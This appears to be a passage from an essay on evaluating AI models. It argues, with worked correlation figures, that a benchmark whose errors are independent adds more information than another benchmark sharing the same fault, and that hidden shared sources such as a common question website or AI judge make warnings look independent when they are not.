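Once we know how capable a model really is, knowing its result on one benchmark should not help us predict its result on the other. The scores can still be highly correlated as long as this condition holds.

A benchmark with a different fault therefore adds far more information than another with the same fault. On the flawed dashboard, the average of forty benchmarks had a squared correlation of 0.50 with the true capability. Two benchmarks of the same quality but with unrelated errors would reach 0.53. Adding a forty-first benchmark with the old fault would leave the dashboard's squared correlation at 0.50. Adding one with an unrelated fault could raise it to 0.61, but only if the new benchmark received more than a third of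 the total weight. In a plain average of all forty-one, it would have almost no effect.

The new benchmark would correlate with each of the others at only 0.365, so an analyst who sees only the scores might think it tests something else or is noisy. To decide whether it is an independent check, the analyst needs to know how it was made and run. Annan and Hargreaves point out that someone who knows of no connection between two pieces of evidence will treat them as independent. Likewise, an analyst who doesn't know that two benchmarks' questions came from the same website, or that the same AI judge scored both, will count two warnings where there may be only one.
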